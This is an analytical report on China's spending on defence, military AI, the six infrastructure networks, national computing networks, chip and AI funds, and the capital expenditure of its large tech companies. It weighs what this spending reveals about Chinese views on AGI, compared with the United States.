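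Satellite images of factories are another source of evidence. The Long Term Strategy Group supported its spending estimate with images showing that an aircraft plant in Chengdu expanded between 2019 and 2024, probably to mass-produce the J-20 stealth fighter. Analysts can study missile plants the same way, but a bigger plant shows only that China can produce more, not how much it produces. Procurement notices, in which military units invite bids or name the winners, are more specific, but the armed forces are unlikely to advertise their most sensitive missile orders.

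Corruption weakens the link between money spent and weapons that work. In 2023 investigators focused on rocket and missile purchases, and they later turned to most of the defence industry. The US Department of War links corruption to faulty lids on missile silos. The Straits Times reported that the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, had shrunk from seven members to two in 2026. Neither the corruption nor the investigations appeared to restrain military spending in 2025, according to SIPRI. Some of the money that looks like evidence of China's priorities may have been stolen or wasted.

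### AI inside the armed forces

Chinese military planners expect AI to matter in war. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) divides its modernisation into mechanisation (supplying vehicles and machines), "informatisation" (connecting forces through sensors and networks) and "intelligentisation" (adding AI to analyse information, support decisions and control uncrewed weapons). One of its public goals for 2027 is to speed up all three together.

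The PLA's core operational concept is "multi-domain precision warfare", in which a network would gather data from sensors on land, at sea, in the air and in space. AI would process the data quickly and help commanders find weak points in American forces, which they could then attack with the best-placed weapons. The Department of War thinks the PLA is almost certainly also working to use AI in wargames, where officers test plans against units that imitate the US military. The war in Ukraine has added to China's interest in autonomous weapons.

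None of this requires AGI. A system that finds ships in satellite images can be useful even if it does nothing else, and it may need far less compute than a leading language model. The doctrine is therefore good evidence that the PLA values AI, but weak evidence about whether its leaders accept the scaling view.

The available estimate of China's military AI spending is modest and dates from 2020. CBS News cites a figure from CSET, a Georgetown research centre, of more than $1.6 billion a year. That is about as much as China probably spends on fusion, and about 0.7% of the official defence budget for 2024. It falls within the range of roughly $0.3 billion to $2.8 billion that Acharya and Arnold's figures imply for military AI research in 2018, but the comparison is rough because research and purchases are different kinds of spending.

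Some researchers study military AI by searching procurement notices for AI-related terms, sorting the contracts by purpose and adding up the stated prices. This can show whether units are buying drones, translation software or tools for maintaining vehicles. But the sample leaves out secret contracts and work that military institutes do themselves. Some notices give no price. Others mention AI although most of the money goes on ordinary hardware, while an order for a missile may not mention the AI in its guidance system. The PLA publishes no total for AI purchases, so researchers cannot check their results against one.

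### Why missile spending says little about scaling

The missile build-up has a more immediate purpose than preparing for AGI. By the end of 2027 the PLA is meant to be able to win a war over Taiwan, deter or restrain American involvement, and discourage other countries from exploiting the conflict. Chinese missiles and other strike weapons could hit targets as far as 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles from the mainland, which would endanger American forces coming to Taiwan's aid. A larger nuclear force would make it riskier for America to intervene at all.

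The Department of War dates the internal decision on the 2027 goals to late 2019, about three years before the release of ChatGPT. The original decision therefore can't have been based on a view of today's AI models, though leaders could have changed course since then. The goals also don't depend on a planned invasion date. In March 2026, American intelligence agencies judged that China had no current plan to invade in 2027 and no fixed timetable for unification, according to La Nouvelle Tribune.

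Missile spending is compatible with very different beliefs about AI. A leader would want these missiles whether they thought AGI was impossible or expected it in 2035. Even a leader who expected superintelligence within a few years might want more nuclear weapons in case America developed it first.

Missiles and large AI models also depend on different factories and skills. Missile makers need rocket propellant, airframes and guidance systems, and the warheads need plutonium or highly enriched uranium. AI developers need advanced chips, data centres and specialists in machine learning. Some engineers and electronics could move between the two, but closing a missile plant wouldn't give China a factory for AI chips. China could move money more easily. A tenth of the 2026 defence budget, about $28 billion, could buy a great deal of compute if China could obtain the chips.

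### What a shift towards superintelligence would look like

Leaders who expected superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage soon would have a strong reason to move money towards it. Weapons that take a decade to develop would look like a poor investment if they might be obsolete by the time they were ready.

The shift might appear in procurement data as orders for thousands of advanced AI chips, large data centres on military sites, and long-term contracts for electricity or rented compute. The contracts would be for training general-purpose models rather than narrow tools such as target recognition. If the defence budget kept growing at about 7%, orders for ships and aircraft might slow to free up money for this spending. A small rise in the number of procurement notices mentioning AI would be much weaker evidence, since it could reflect ordinary use of the technology or the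 term's popularity.

China might also hide such a project or give it to a civilian laboratory or a state-owned company. The project would then not appear in military notices, and analysts would have to look for its chips, buildings and power supply. A lack of military contracts for very large models would therefore be evidence against a PLA programme, but it wouldn't rule out a national one.

Long-lived weapons may be a better test than missiles. The PLA is developing combat aircraft that the Department of War expects to enter service by 2035, and its navy aims to build six more aircraft carriers by then. These plans suggest that the PLA expects such weapons to remain useful well into the 2030s. But America is making similar purchases while its companies spend far more on AI. In 2025 it allocated $9.9 billion to a new class of nuclear-armed submarine and $13.9 billion to another submarine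 class, according to SIPRI.

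## Power, transport and computing networks

China plans to invest about 5 trillion yuan a year in six kinds of infrastructure between 2026 and 2030, more than two and a half times its official defence budget for 2026. Computing is one of the six, but most of the money is for water, power lines, pipes and other things China would need even without AI.

### Power, water and railways

The power grid will receive more than 5 trillion yuan over the five years, according to Xinhua's *China's massive infrastructure push targets domestic demand, growth stabilization* (2026). The money will pay for long-distance lines, links between provinces, and better city and rural networks. State Grid, the state-owned company that runs most of the system, plans to invest up to 4 trillion yuan, according to the IEA's *15th Five-Year Plan for Power Grid Development* (2026). That is 40% more than in the previous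 five years, and would raise its average annual investment from about 570 billion yuan to up to 800 billion. State Grid covers its costs mainly through electricity charges and borrowing.

Power stations are a separate expense. The largest project is a group of five hydropower stations on the lower Yarlung Tsangpo, a Tibetan river that flows into India as the Brahmaputra. Construction began in July 2025 under a new state-owned company, China Yajiang Group, at an officially estimated cost of 1.2 trillion yuan. The stations will not be finished until the 2030s, but should then generate about 300 billion kilowatt-hours a year, three times as much as the Three Gorges Dam and about 3% of China's current consumption. The government put the project in its five-year plan in 2021, before the boom in large language models, so AI can't have been the original reason for it.

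Water projects will cost more than 6 trillion yuan by 2030, or about 1.2 trillion a year. They include flood defences, irrigation and canals that carry water from wet regions to dry ones. Few of these earn much revenue, so government bonds and loans from policy banks will pay for most of them. Private investors put 10.8 billion yuan into water networks in the first half of 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). That is less than 2% of planned spending for that period.

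China invested about 850 billion yuan in railways in 2024, mostly through the state-owned China State Railway Group, which borrows heavily. Most railway building falls outside the six networks. Xu (2026), in *NDRC*, reports that the planning commission counts general transport among five further areas with room for investment. The logistics network would fill particular gaps in the system, such as the main container port areas, about half of which lack their own rail link.

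### The six networks programme

In April 2026 the Politburo, the Party's top policymaking body, called for more construction of water, power, computing, communications, underground pipe and logistics networks. The government had built such networks for decades, but this was the first time it had combined its biggest infrastructure projects in one programme, according to The Straits Times' *Six Networks*.

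One commentary put the programme at 7 trillion yuan by the end of 2026 and 10 trillion by 2030. The 7 trillion figure is official, but it covers more than the six networks. Zheng Shanjie, the head of the NDRC, estimated that investment in the networks "and related key areas" would exceed 7 trillion yuan in 2026 alone. MNI's *China's 2026 GDP Growth Likely CNY6 Trillion* (2026) reported that he had used the same figure in March, before the Politburo meeting, for new government-led investment in fields including transport, AI, education and medical care.

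The 10 trillion figure is too low, since the plans for water and the power grid alone exceed it. Caixin's *China’s Next Infrastructure Push Is Bigger — and More Complicated* (2026) gives a projection of 25 trillion yuan ($3.7 trillion) over five years. China Securities, a brokerage, estimates more than 26 trillion, nearly 50% above investment in the same six sectors from 2021 to 2025. On that estimate, China would have spent about two-thirds of the money even at its earlier pace.

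Officials have given separate figures for four of the networks. The last row of the table shows what remains of Caixin's 25 trillion after subtracting those figures.

| Network | Planned investment, 2026–30 (trillion yuan) | Expected main source of money |
|---|---|---|
| Water | more than 6 | Government bonds and policy banks |
| Power grid | more than 5 | Grid companies |
| Underground pipes | about 5 | Public money, and investors who receive operating rights |
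| Computing | 4 | Companies, both state-owned and private |
| Communications and logistics | about 5 | Telecoms companies and public-private partnerships |

The central government will pay for only part of this. Lider's *Kina planira bilijunska ulaganja u novu infrastrukturu*, a Croatian account of a Xinhua report, lists 755 billion yuan from the central budget and 1 trillion from ultra-long bonds, which together would cover a quarter of the 7 trillion yuan expected in 2026. In August the NDRC was still working out how to finance the rest. According to Sinocism's *NDRC Convenes Coordination Meeting on Major Projects for the Six Networks*, it wanted government investment to attract other funding and planned to improve pricing rules. Local governments used to pay much of the cost, but their income from land sales has fallen to less than half its 2021 peak. The 25 trillion yuan is therefore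 a projection rather than a budget, and it depends on many other investors.

### How much is for computing

The NDRC expects computing networks to attract 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new direct investment between 2026 and 2030. That is 16% of the 25 trillion yuan, and less than China plans to spend on gas, water and heating pipes. It comes to 800 billion yuan a year, or about 0.6% of the NDRC's figure for 2025 GDP, 140 trillion yuan.

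In June 2026 Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported a smaller figure, describing a draft plan to spend 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of them. The money would come mainly from government bonds and state investment funds. The total excludes spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

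Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) replied that officials had projected about 2 trillion yuan of investment when they issued guidelines for national data infrastructure in January 2025. The matching sums are a good reason not to treat the 2 trillion as a sudden increase. They don't prove that the two plans are the same, because the draft Bloomberg reported added details about operators and domestic chips.

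The NDRC's 4 trillion yuan may include the state's 2 trillion and private spending. That would explain why the NDRC's spokesperson said computing relies mainly on investment by companies, while Bloomberg's sources stressed government bonds. Even the larger figure averages about $118 billion a year. Trivium expects the largest American cloud companies to spend $760 billion in 2026, more than six times as much. Some of the gap reflects China's lower costs for labour, construction and components.

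### East Data, West Compute

The government launched "East Data, West Compute" in February 2022 to move computing work from the crowded east to western provinces with cheaper land and power. It chose eight hubs with ten data-centre clusters. Four hubs are in the west and north, in Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia. The other four serve the regions around Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and Chengdu-Chongqing. Planners have since added three zones to coordinate computing with electricity supply.

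Inner Mongolia shows why the western sites are attractive. Renewable power there costs about 0.35 yuan (5 cents) per kilowatt-hour, and outside air can cool the machines for nearly ten months a year, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). Signals reach Beijing in no more than 5 milliseconds. By mid-2026, 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had moved into the region, with combined investment of more than 200 billion yuan.

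The regional capital, Hohhot, has about 125 exaflops of computing capacity, 96% of it for AI. (An exaflop is a quintillion calculations a second.) The city offers 128 million yuan a year in support, including 50 million in computing vouchers, and has set up a 3 billion yuan technology fund (廉 2026). These sums are tiny compared with the companies' own investment, so cheap power and proximity to Beijing probably matter more.

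Computing tasks that need an immediate response have to run close to their users. Langfang, an hour's drive from Beijing, has 36 data centres that handle such tasks and serve companies including Huawei and JD.com, according to Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026). Training a model or rendering a film can happen farther away because a short delay does little harm.

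The national computing network is meant to let customers use all these sites as if they were one. Data centres list their spare capacity on a shared platform, customers submit jobs, and software sends each job to a suitable centre over fast fibre links. The national marketplace has more than 10,000 business users and 200 providers. According to 汪's *“六张网”建设有新进展* (2026), China had laid 145 main cables around the hubs by the end of 2025, which cut the delay between any two hubs to 20 milliseconds or less. A government plan provides for faster links and a single national system to monitor and schedule computing, according to Global Times' *China unveils 2030 roadmap for next-generation networks*.

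Sending a whole job to one distant centre is fairly easy, but splitting one training run between centres is much harder because the chips must constantly exchange results. Liu Yunjie, a network scientist at Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing, writes in the Party journal *Qiushi* that on ordinary networks, losing more than 0.5% of data packets halves transmission efficiency, and losing more than 1% reduces it almost to zero (translated in Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*).

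Liu reports that training across sites 2,000 kilometres apart has reached 98% of the efficiency of a single site. If this works for the largest models, China could partly make up for small or weak clusters by combining them. But Liu's laboratory develops such networks, and an efficiency figure is hard to interpret without the size of the model and the number of chips. At best, networking lets China make fuller use of the chips it already has.

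### Which chips the network must use

The draft plan that Bloomberg described would require at least 80% of the network's technology, including its AI chips, to come from domestic suppliers such as Huawei, though this rule was still under discussion. The NDRC is already guiding developers to adapt their models to Chinese chips, and *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes procurement mandates, tax breaks and informal guidance that steer state-linked data centres away from Nvidia. In May 2026 nine types of Chinese AI chip passed an official security review, which allows organisations with stricter security requirements to buy them.

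The 80% rule would make the network's growth depend on how many chips Chinese factories can produce. The draft's goal is to connect the country's scattered data centres by 2028, but Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* warns that limited domestic production could delay it. The rule suggests that Beijing also wants to support its own chipmakers and protect itself from future export controls, because a government that cared only about having the most compute soon would probably accept any chip it could buy.

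### Idle and badly placed data centres

China's installed AI computing capacity reached 2,185 exaflops in June 2026, up 177% in a year. This figure measures what the machines could do at full speed, not how much work they do.

There is good evidence that some of this capacity is underused. Liu, who wants the network to expand, writes that China needs to make more use of its western data centres and improve their links with the east. A manager at the Zhengzhou hub of a national supercomputing network said better scheduling raised the network's utilisation from below 50% to full load. His company helps run the hub, so he may have overstated the full-load figure, but he had less reason to exaggerate the earlier underuse. RAND also found that China allocated AI chips to companies inefficiently.

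Xi Jinping visited the Inner Mongolian hub at Ulanqab in October 2026. He praised its growth but warned against disorderly expansion and "involution-style" competition, a Chinese term for exhausting rivalry that benefits no one. Government researchers have warned that departments could duplicate investment by planning separately. The targets for local officials that Schaefer described help explain why provinces might build computing centres without enough customers.

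None of this gives a national rate of idle capacity. The problem may also be shrinking, because daily use of Chinese AI models rose more than a thousandfold in the two years to March 2026. Idle centres and a shortage of compute can exist at the same time, because a laboratory training a leading model needs thousands of advanced chips working closely together and gains little from an underused centre in another province with a few hundred older ones.

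### What China would build without AI

Water systems, underground pipes and most logistics projects have little to do with AI. *“六张网”何以成扩大内需发力点？* (王, 2026) presents the six networks mainly as a way to raise domestic demand and fix weaknesses in existing infrastructure. It cites an estimate that every trillion yuan of traditional infrastructure investment directly adds 0.7 to 0.9 trillion yuan to GDP. Consumers are spending little and the property market is in a long slump, so the government has a strong reason to build the networks even if it expects nothing from AI.

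Spending on the power grid is harder to classify because planners want to connect wind and solar farms, move power between regions and strengthen rural supply, all of which they would do without AI. But Yu notes that officials increasingly justify new power projects as support for "green computing". Officials may have added the AI justification to some projects after planners had decided to build them.

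Electricity use gives a rough idea of AI's real share. From January to May 2026, internet data services used 40.3 billion of the 4,202 billion kilowatt-hours that China consumed, or about 1%. Their use grew by 44.6% in a year, but this was about 5% of the growth in national consumption. Electric vehicle charging and battery swapping added almost twice as much. The category probably misses some data centres, since another estimate puts data centres' yearly consumption at nearly twice the output of the Three Gorges Dam, or around 2% of the national total.

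If data centres account for 5 to 10% of the growth in electricity demand, a similar share of the grid plan would be 250 to 500 billion yuan. Adding the 4 trillion for computing gives about 4.3 to 4.5 trillion, or 17 to 18% of the six networks programme. Some communications spending also serves AI, while some of the computing money goes to ordinary data storage and scientific work. A fifth is therefore a reasonable upper estimate of AI's share, and the 25 trillion total is a poor measure of China's commitment to AI.

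### Does abundant electricity give China an advantage?

China generates about twice as much electricity as America, and some investors expect this to help it win in AI. Goldman Sachs projects that by 2030 China will have about 400 gigawatts of spare power capacity, three times what all the world's data centres will need (Gordon 2026, *China could be the 'big winner' in the AI race*). In America, ageing infrastructure and a shortage of generating capacity have pushed up electricity prices in some states with many data centres.

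Power is also cheap in China's west. Baidu's chief financial officer told investors that it can cost 5 cents per kilowatt-hour in Ningxia and Gansu, compared with 40 cents in parts of America, and that power can make up about 35% of the cost of running AI models. The 40-cent figure looks like a household price in an expensive state. American industrial users paid about 8 cents on average in 2024. If power is 35% of the cost at 8 cents, paying 5 cents instead would cut the total by about 13%. That saving would help a company selling AI services on thin margins, but it wouldn't decide which country builds the best model.

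Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, disputes the whole argument in an essay for ChinaTalk. She points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, which official figures for early 2026 support (64%), and that China has less electricity per person than America. These points weaken any argument based on China's total generation, but they do little to weaken Goldman's projection of spare capacity, which already excludes the power that factories and households use.

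Her other objection is much stronger. Electricity can't replace the advanced chips and memory that China lacks. American industry estimates often put an AI data centre at around $50 billion per gigawatt, including chips. At that price, the full 4 trillion yuan planned for computing would pay for about 12 gigawatts, or 3% of Goldman's projected surplus. Even if Chinese data centres cost only a third as much, the centres it paid for would use less than a tenth of the surplus. China would run out of money or chips for its data centres long before it ran out of power.

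Qian accepts that cheap electricity helps China run chips that need more power for the same work. She concludes that extra power wouldn't let China overtake America if American companies slowed their AI development, but her argument covers only a limited period. Over a longer period, China's spare electricity capacity would become a real advantage if Chinese factories learned to make good AI chips in large numbers, or if America couldn't power all the chips it bought.

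## State and private money for AI and chips

Private technology companies pay for most of China's AI data centres. The state supports the industry through chip funds, start-up funds, laboratories and cheaper computing, and much of this support never appears as a yearly budget. China as a whole invests far less in AI than America does, although its government's public commitments are larger.

### State support, from chips to users

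The state invests in chips mainly through the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. Its third phase began in May 2024 with registered capital of 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion at the time), slightly more than the first two phases combined. The finance ministry and large state banks are among the shareholders, and the fund has a life of 15 years. Acharya and Arnold estimated that the Big Fund had earlier invested about a fifth of its capital a year. At that pace, the third phase would invest about 69 billion yuan ($10 billion) a year for five years. If it spread its capital evenly over 15 years, it would invest about 23 billion yuan a year.

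*China's next five-year bet on AI*, a MERICS commentary by Arcesati, cites a Bloomberg report that the government plans up to 500 billion yuan of additional subsidies for semiconductor companies. That would exceed the whole third phase, but it is a reported plan rather than a budget. The state also pays for software that makes Chinese chips usable. According to RAND, it funds two companies, Denglin Technology and Moore Threads, to develop alternatives to CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI developers use to program their chips.

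In January 2025, the state set up a separate fund of about 60 billion yuan for AI start-ups, which is the $8.2 billion fund in RAND's survey. The Big Fund's third phase is one of the AI fund's investors, so adding the two funds would count some money twice. If the AI fund also invested a fifth of its capital each year, it would spend about $1.6 billion a year, roughly what China spends on fusion.

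The National Venture Capital Guidance Fund, which started in December 2025, has a wider scope. RAND links it to embodied AI (AI that acts and learns in the physical world, as in robots and vehicles), but it also covers fields such as quantum technology and hydrogen energy. Officials hope to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan from local governments and private investors over 20 years, or about 50 billion yuan a year, though Chinese guidance funds have often raised far less than their targets.

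The largest potential commitment in computing is a draft plan to spend 2 trillion yuan on state data centres over five years. Neither the NDRC nor the finance ministry had announced it when Avcioglu's *China preparing $295B plan to fund nationwide AI infrastructure push* (2026) described it in June. Including the power grid could raise the total to at least 5 trillion yuan, though much of the increase would probably be grid investment that China had already planned. Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* adds that bank loans and private capital would supplement government bonds and state funds, so the 2 trillion yuan would not all be public money.

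The computing subsidies already in place, such as Hohhot's vouchers, are much smaller. Ngai and Leung (2026) write in *China isn’t trying to beat the U.S. at AI*, an extract from their book on Chinese business, that some provinces halve electricity costs for certain data centres. A one-gigawatt data centre running at full load would use about 3.1 billion yuan of electricity a year at Inner Mongolian prices, so halving the bill would save 1.5 billion. That is about 1% of the upfront cost of such a centre, which Ekonomim's *TikTok’un sahibi ByteDance’tan Çin’de dev yatırım* puts at about 160 billion yuan.

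If the same discount had applied to all the electricity that official figures attribute to data services, it would have cost about 7 billion yuan ($1 billion) in the first five months of 2026. The real cost was probably lower, because only some provinces offer the discount.

State laboratories such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Lab and Zhejiang Lab draw on central and local research money, so at least some of their funding is already part of the government's science spending. Acharya and Arnold estimated that total public spending on civilian AI research was about 12 to 39 billion yuan in 2018. Government science spending has since grown by roughly half, and AI's share of it has almost certainly risen, so the total is now probably several tens of billions of yuan a year.

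In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the AI+ initiative, which promotes the use of AI across the economy. It calls for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Arcesati reads these targets as signals to officials and companies about where to direct their efforts. The factories, hospitals and local governments that adopt AI pay many of the costs, and she notes that the local governments are short of cash. These adopters' AI purchases are scattered across thousands of ordinary budgets, mixed with other spending on software and equipment.

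Beijing's economic goals help explain why it spreads its support so widely. According to RAND, Beijing wants China to have a $100 billion AI industry by 2030, and wants AI to add over $1 trillion in value across the rest of the economy, more than ten times as much.

### What the large companies spend

Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, had capital expenditure of 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, 527% more than a year earlier, according to 李 (2026) in *腾讯再投814亿元加码AI，投入产出拐点何时出现？*. The increase looks steep partly because Tencent spent only about 13 billion yuan in the same quarter of 2025. Its total for the first nine months of 2026 was 166.2 billion yuan, nearly three times the total for the same months of 2025. Tencent expects to keep spending at about the third-quarter rate through 2027 and to reduce spending gradually from 2028, according to HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發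 資本開支料28年始回落*.

Tencent's capital expenditure also understates its commitment to AI, because the company records prepayments for compute under operating cash flow. The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* reports that Tencent's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, was minus 69.1 billion yuan in the third quarter. Without the prepayments, it would have been plus 16.9 billion. Tencent therefore prepaid about 86 billion yuan, more than its capital expenditure for the quarter.

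Alibaba's capital expenditure was 50.5 billion yuan in the same quarter, 60% more than a year earlier. Its total for that quarter and the previous one was more than 118 billion yuan, according to 饶 (2026) in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. The company had earlier promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan over three years, more than it had invested in AI and cloud infrastructure in the previous decade. Some of the increase reflects higher prices for chip components rather than more machines.

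Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, expects investment to peak in 2027 and the first half of 2028. In September the company said it planned to have more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity worldwide by 2032, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. Two months later Wu warned that Alibaba might lower its long-term computing targets and overall investment plan. America had just restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*.

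ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is a private company, so figures for its spending come mostly from unnamed sources. In May it raised its 2026 capital expenditure budget by at least 25% and gave domestic chips a larger share, according to Feng (2026), in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*. It later considered spending as much as $70 billion, more than double its 2025 total, and secured a loan of $29.6 billion, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance gets $37.6b loan, Asia’s second-largest in 2026*. Its net profit margin fell from 26% in 2023 to about 16.7% in the first half of 2026 as it invested more in AI, according to 凤凰网科技's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026).

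ByteDance has also held preliminary talks with data-centre suppliers about 5 to 6 gigawatts of new capacity in Ulanqab. At Ekonomim's price per gigawatt, this would cost 800 to 960 billion yuan, or up to about $140 billion. ByteDance would probably not pay all of it directly. It rents nearly all its data-centre space, according to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm cited in 聯合新聞網's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶*. The landlord pays for a rented building, and the tenant counts the rent as a running cost.

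If Alibaba spent all of 2026 at the pace of these two quarters, and Tencent's fourth quarter matched its third, the two would spend about 480 billion yuan ($71 billion) that year. Adding ByteDance's maximum would bring the total to about $140 billion. SemiAnalysis forecast a lower total of about $100 billion for these three companies and Baidu, up from about $35 billion in 2024.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to $725 billion in 2026. The Chinese total is about a fifth of that by the higher estimate and about a seventh by SemiAnalysis's estimate. Both countries' figures include some spending outside AI, such as Alibaba's and Amazon's investment in their shopping businesses.

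The higher Chinese estimate exceeds the $118 billion a year that the NDRC expects all investors to put into computing networks. The NDRC may not count the companies' data centres abroad, or it may have underestimated how fast the companies would increase their spending.

### Money for the start-ups

DeepSeek, the Hangzhou laboratory whose cheap and capable model shook stock markets in 2025, has raised about 100 billion yuan in one funding round. It first sought 50 billion, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. Tencent and the battery maker CATL were among the largest investors. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions also took part. Some of the funding for China's "private" AI laboratories therefore comes from the state.

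This is still far less than OpenAI and Anthropic have raised, which is more than $100 billion each. Ekonomim reports that DeepSeek is developing a data centre of about one gigawatt in Ulanqab. At 160 billion yuan per gigawatt, it would cost more than the entire round, so DeepSeek would need more funding, customer revenue or partners to finish it.

The AI start-up Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, launched a $5 billion sale of shares and bonds convertible into shares in 2026. It plans to use the proceeds of a domestic stock-market listing to pursue AGI, according to Semafor. Moonshot and DeepSeek, two other start-ups, are also preparing to list their shares.

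A listing gives these companies access to many more investors, but price competition could make it harder to raise large sums. When DeepSeek released a cheap new model in September 2026, the share prices of its rivals Zhipu and MiniMax fell. Investors who expect low profits will pay less for new shares, and Arcesati notes that many Chinese AI companies are struggling to make any profit.

### Why governments and national totals give opposite impressions

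Companies pay for nearly all AI data centres in America, so a comparison of government spending leaves out most of the American effort. China looks like the bigger spender on that measure. The Big Fund's third phase is larger than the $39 billion that America's CHIPS Act of 2022 provided in grants for chip factories. If Beijing adopts the draft data-centre plan, it will add about $59 billion a year.

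National totals give the opposite impression. In China, company spending plus a full year of the draft state plan would come to about $160 billion to $200 billion, roughly a quarter of what just four American companies planned to spend in 2026. This is a fairer comparison of investment but a poor guide to government policy, because the American total depends mainly on a few boards and their shareholders, and the Chinese total on companies with smaller profits and less access to capital.

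The size of the gap also depends on the measure. Ngai and Leung write that private AI investment in America was 12 times China's when DeepSeek released its reasoning model in January 2025. The ratio of capital expenditure in 2026 is smaller, partly because Chinese companies have since increased their spending. The gap in electrical capacity is also much smaller. SemiAnalysis counts more than 24 gigawatts of completed data centres in China and expects America to have about 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

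China is further behind in AI than its data centre power capacity suggests, because its chips provide less compute per unit of electricity. Goldman Sachs estimates that domestic chips provide only 10 to 30% as much compute per watt as imported ones and require two to four times as much capital spending per unit of compute. At that ratio, $100 billion spent on data centres with domestic chips would buy as much compute as $25 billion to $50 billion spent on centres with imported chips. China therefore probably trails by more in compute than in spending, though its companies still use both kinds of chip.

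### Too little investment, or useful thrift?

In July 2026 the business publication Caixin Global ran a commentary arguing that China invests too little in AI. It begins by contrasting AI companies with older internet platforms, which could add users at almost no cost and became harder for rivals to compete with as each user joined. An AI company has to pay for computing whenever someone uses its model. Its hardware also loses value quickly, and it lacks the network effects that would lock in its users.

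Much of the benefit therefore goes to the rest of the economy instead of the developer. Companies consider only their own returns, so they invest less than would be best for society. According to the commentary, the American stock-market boom helps correct this underinvestment because investors will fund heavy losses in the hope of a breakthrough. In the first quarter of 2026, AI investment accounted for nearly half of America's GDP growth, while in China it added only a fraction of a percentage point.

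The commentary attributes China's low investment to export controls, cautious investors, cheap labour and weak demand after the property slump. It calls for state funds and bank credit to make up the difference. Some projects would be wasteful or redundant, but it argues that this is a smaller danger than falling permanently behind in technology.

Ngai and Leung take a more favourable view of China's lower spending. They argue that Chinese companies often produce more per unit of capital because engineers, electricity and land cost less. An AI engineer in China earns about 402,000 yuan ($57,000) a year, far less than in America. Limited money and compute have also pushed companies to develop cheaper models, release them openly and look for customers abroad. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly describes China's focus on efficiency, adoption and robotics as a different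 bet on AI, and warns that America may be tying its economy to a risky bet on AGI.

The case for thrift based on low wages is stronger for research and software than for data centres. RedNote, a Chinese social media company, plans a 600-megawatt AI centre in Ulanqab for about 15 billion yuan, excluding chips. This works out to 25 billion yuan per gigawatt, or about 16% of the estimated total cost of a gigawatt. Even free land and construction would therefore probably save only a small part of the cost, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same items. The higher price of compute from domestic chips would outweigh that saving.

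Cheap labour also weakens demand for AI. A company saves less by automating an office employee's work in China than in America, because the employee earns less. Ngai and Leung quote an angel investor, Jun Xu, who considers this a bigger problem than the supply of chips or models. China's software market is about a quarter the size of America's $237 billion market. So investing less may be right for Chinese companies' shareholders, even if the Caixin commentary is right that the country would benefit from more investment.

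The Caixin argument also has a gap, because the benefits of AI also cross borders. Chinese companies can learn from foreign research without paying for all of it. Some may also have copied abilities from American models through distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Brookings reports that Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale, though it thinks this explains only part of their progress. A country that can follow cheaply has less reason to pay the full cost of leading. Following would fail if the leading companies kept their best systems private or their advantage grew faster than others could copy it.

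More state money might not buy much more compute in the short term either. In July 2026 Goldman found that customers were filling new Chinese data centres more slowly than expected, partly because domestic and imported chips were scarce. Giving companies more money to compete for the same chips could mainly raise prices. Funding chip factories would address the shortage more directly, but would take years to work.

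The results since July also weaken the claim that Chinese companies are reluctant to invest. Tencent's capital expenditure in the third quarter equalled 39% of its revenue, and Alibaba's equalled 19%. Both had negative free cash flow. These figures suggest that the rebound the Caixin commentary predicted is under way. Chinese investment is still low compared with America's, but the largest companies are now spending heavily relative to their resources.

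### All the fields side by side

The table converts multi-year commitments into yearly averages. It assumes that the two investment funds invest a fifth of their capital each year.

| Field | Amount per year | Period | Kind of money | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure: the six networks | about $740 billion | 2026–30 | Projected investment by governments, state-owned enterprises and private companies | Low: a projection with incomplete financing |
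| Defence | $277 billion | 2026 | Official budget | High for the budget, but actual spending is probably at least 30% higher |
| AI: Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance | about $140 billion | 2026 | Company capital expenditure | Medium: partly projected, with an unofficial upper figure for ByteDance |
| AI: state data centres | about $59 billion | Five years | Draft plan, mainly bonds and state funds | Low: not officially confirmed |
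| Space | about $20 billion | 2025 | Civil and military government spending | Medium: an outside estimate |
| Chips: third phase of the Big Fund | about $10 billion | From 2024 | Fund investments in companies | High for the capital, low for the yearly pace |
| AI: state fund for start-ups | about $1.6 billion | From 2025 | Fund investments in companies | High for the capital, low for the yearly pace |
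| Fusion | $0.5–2 billion | 2022–25 | Public money, including company capital | Low to medium: outside estimates |

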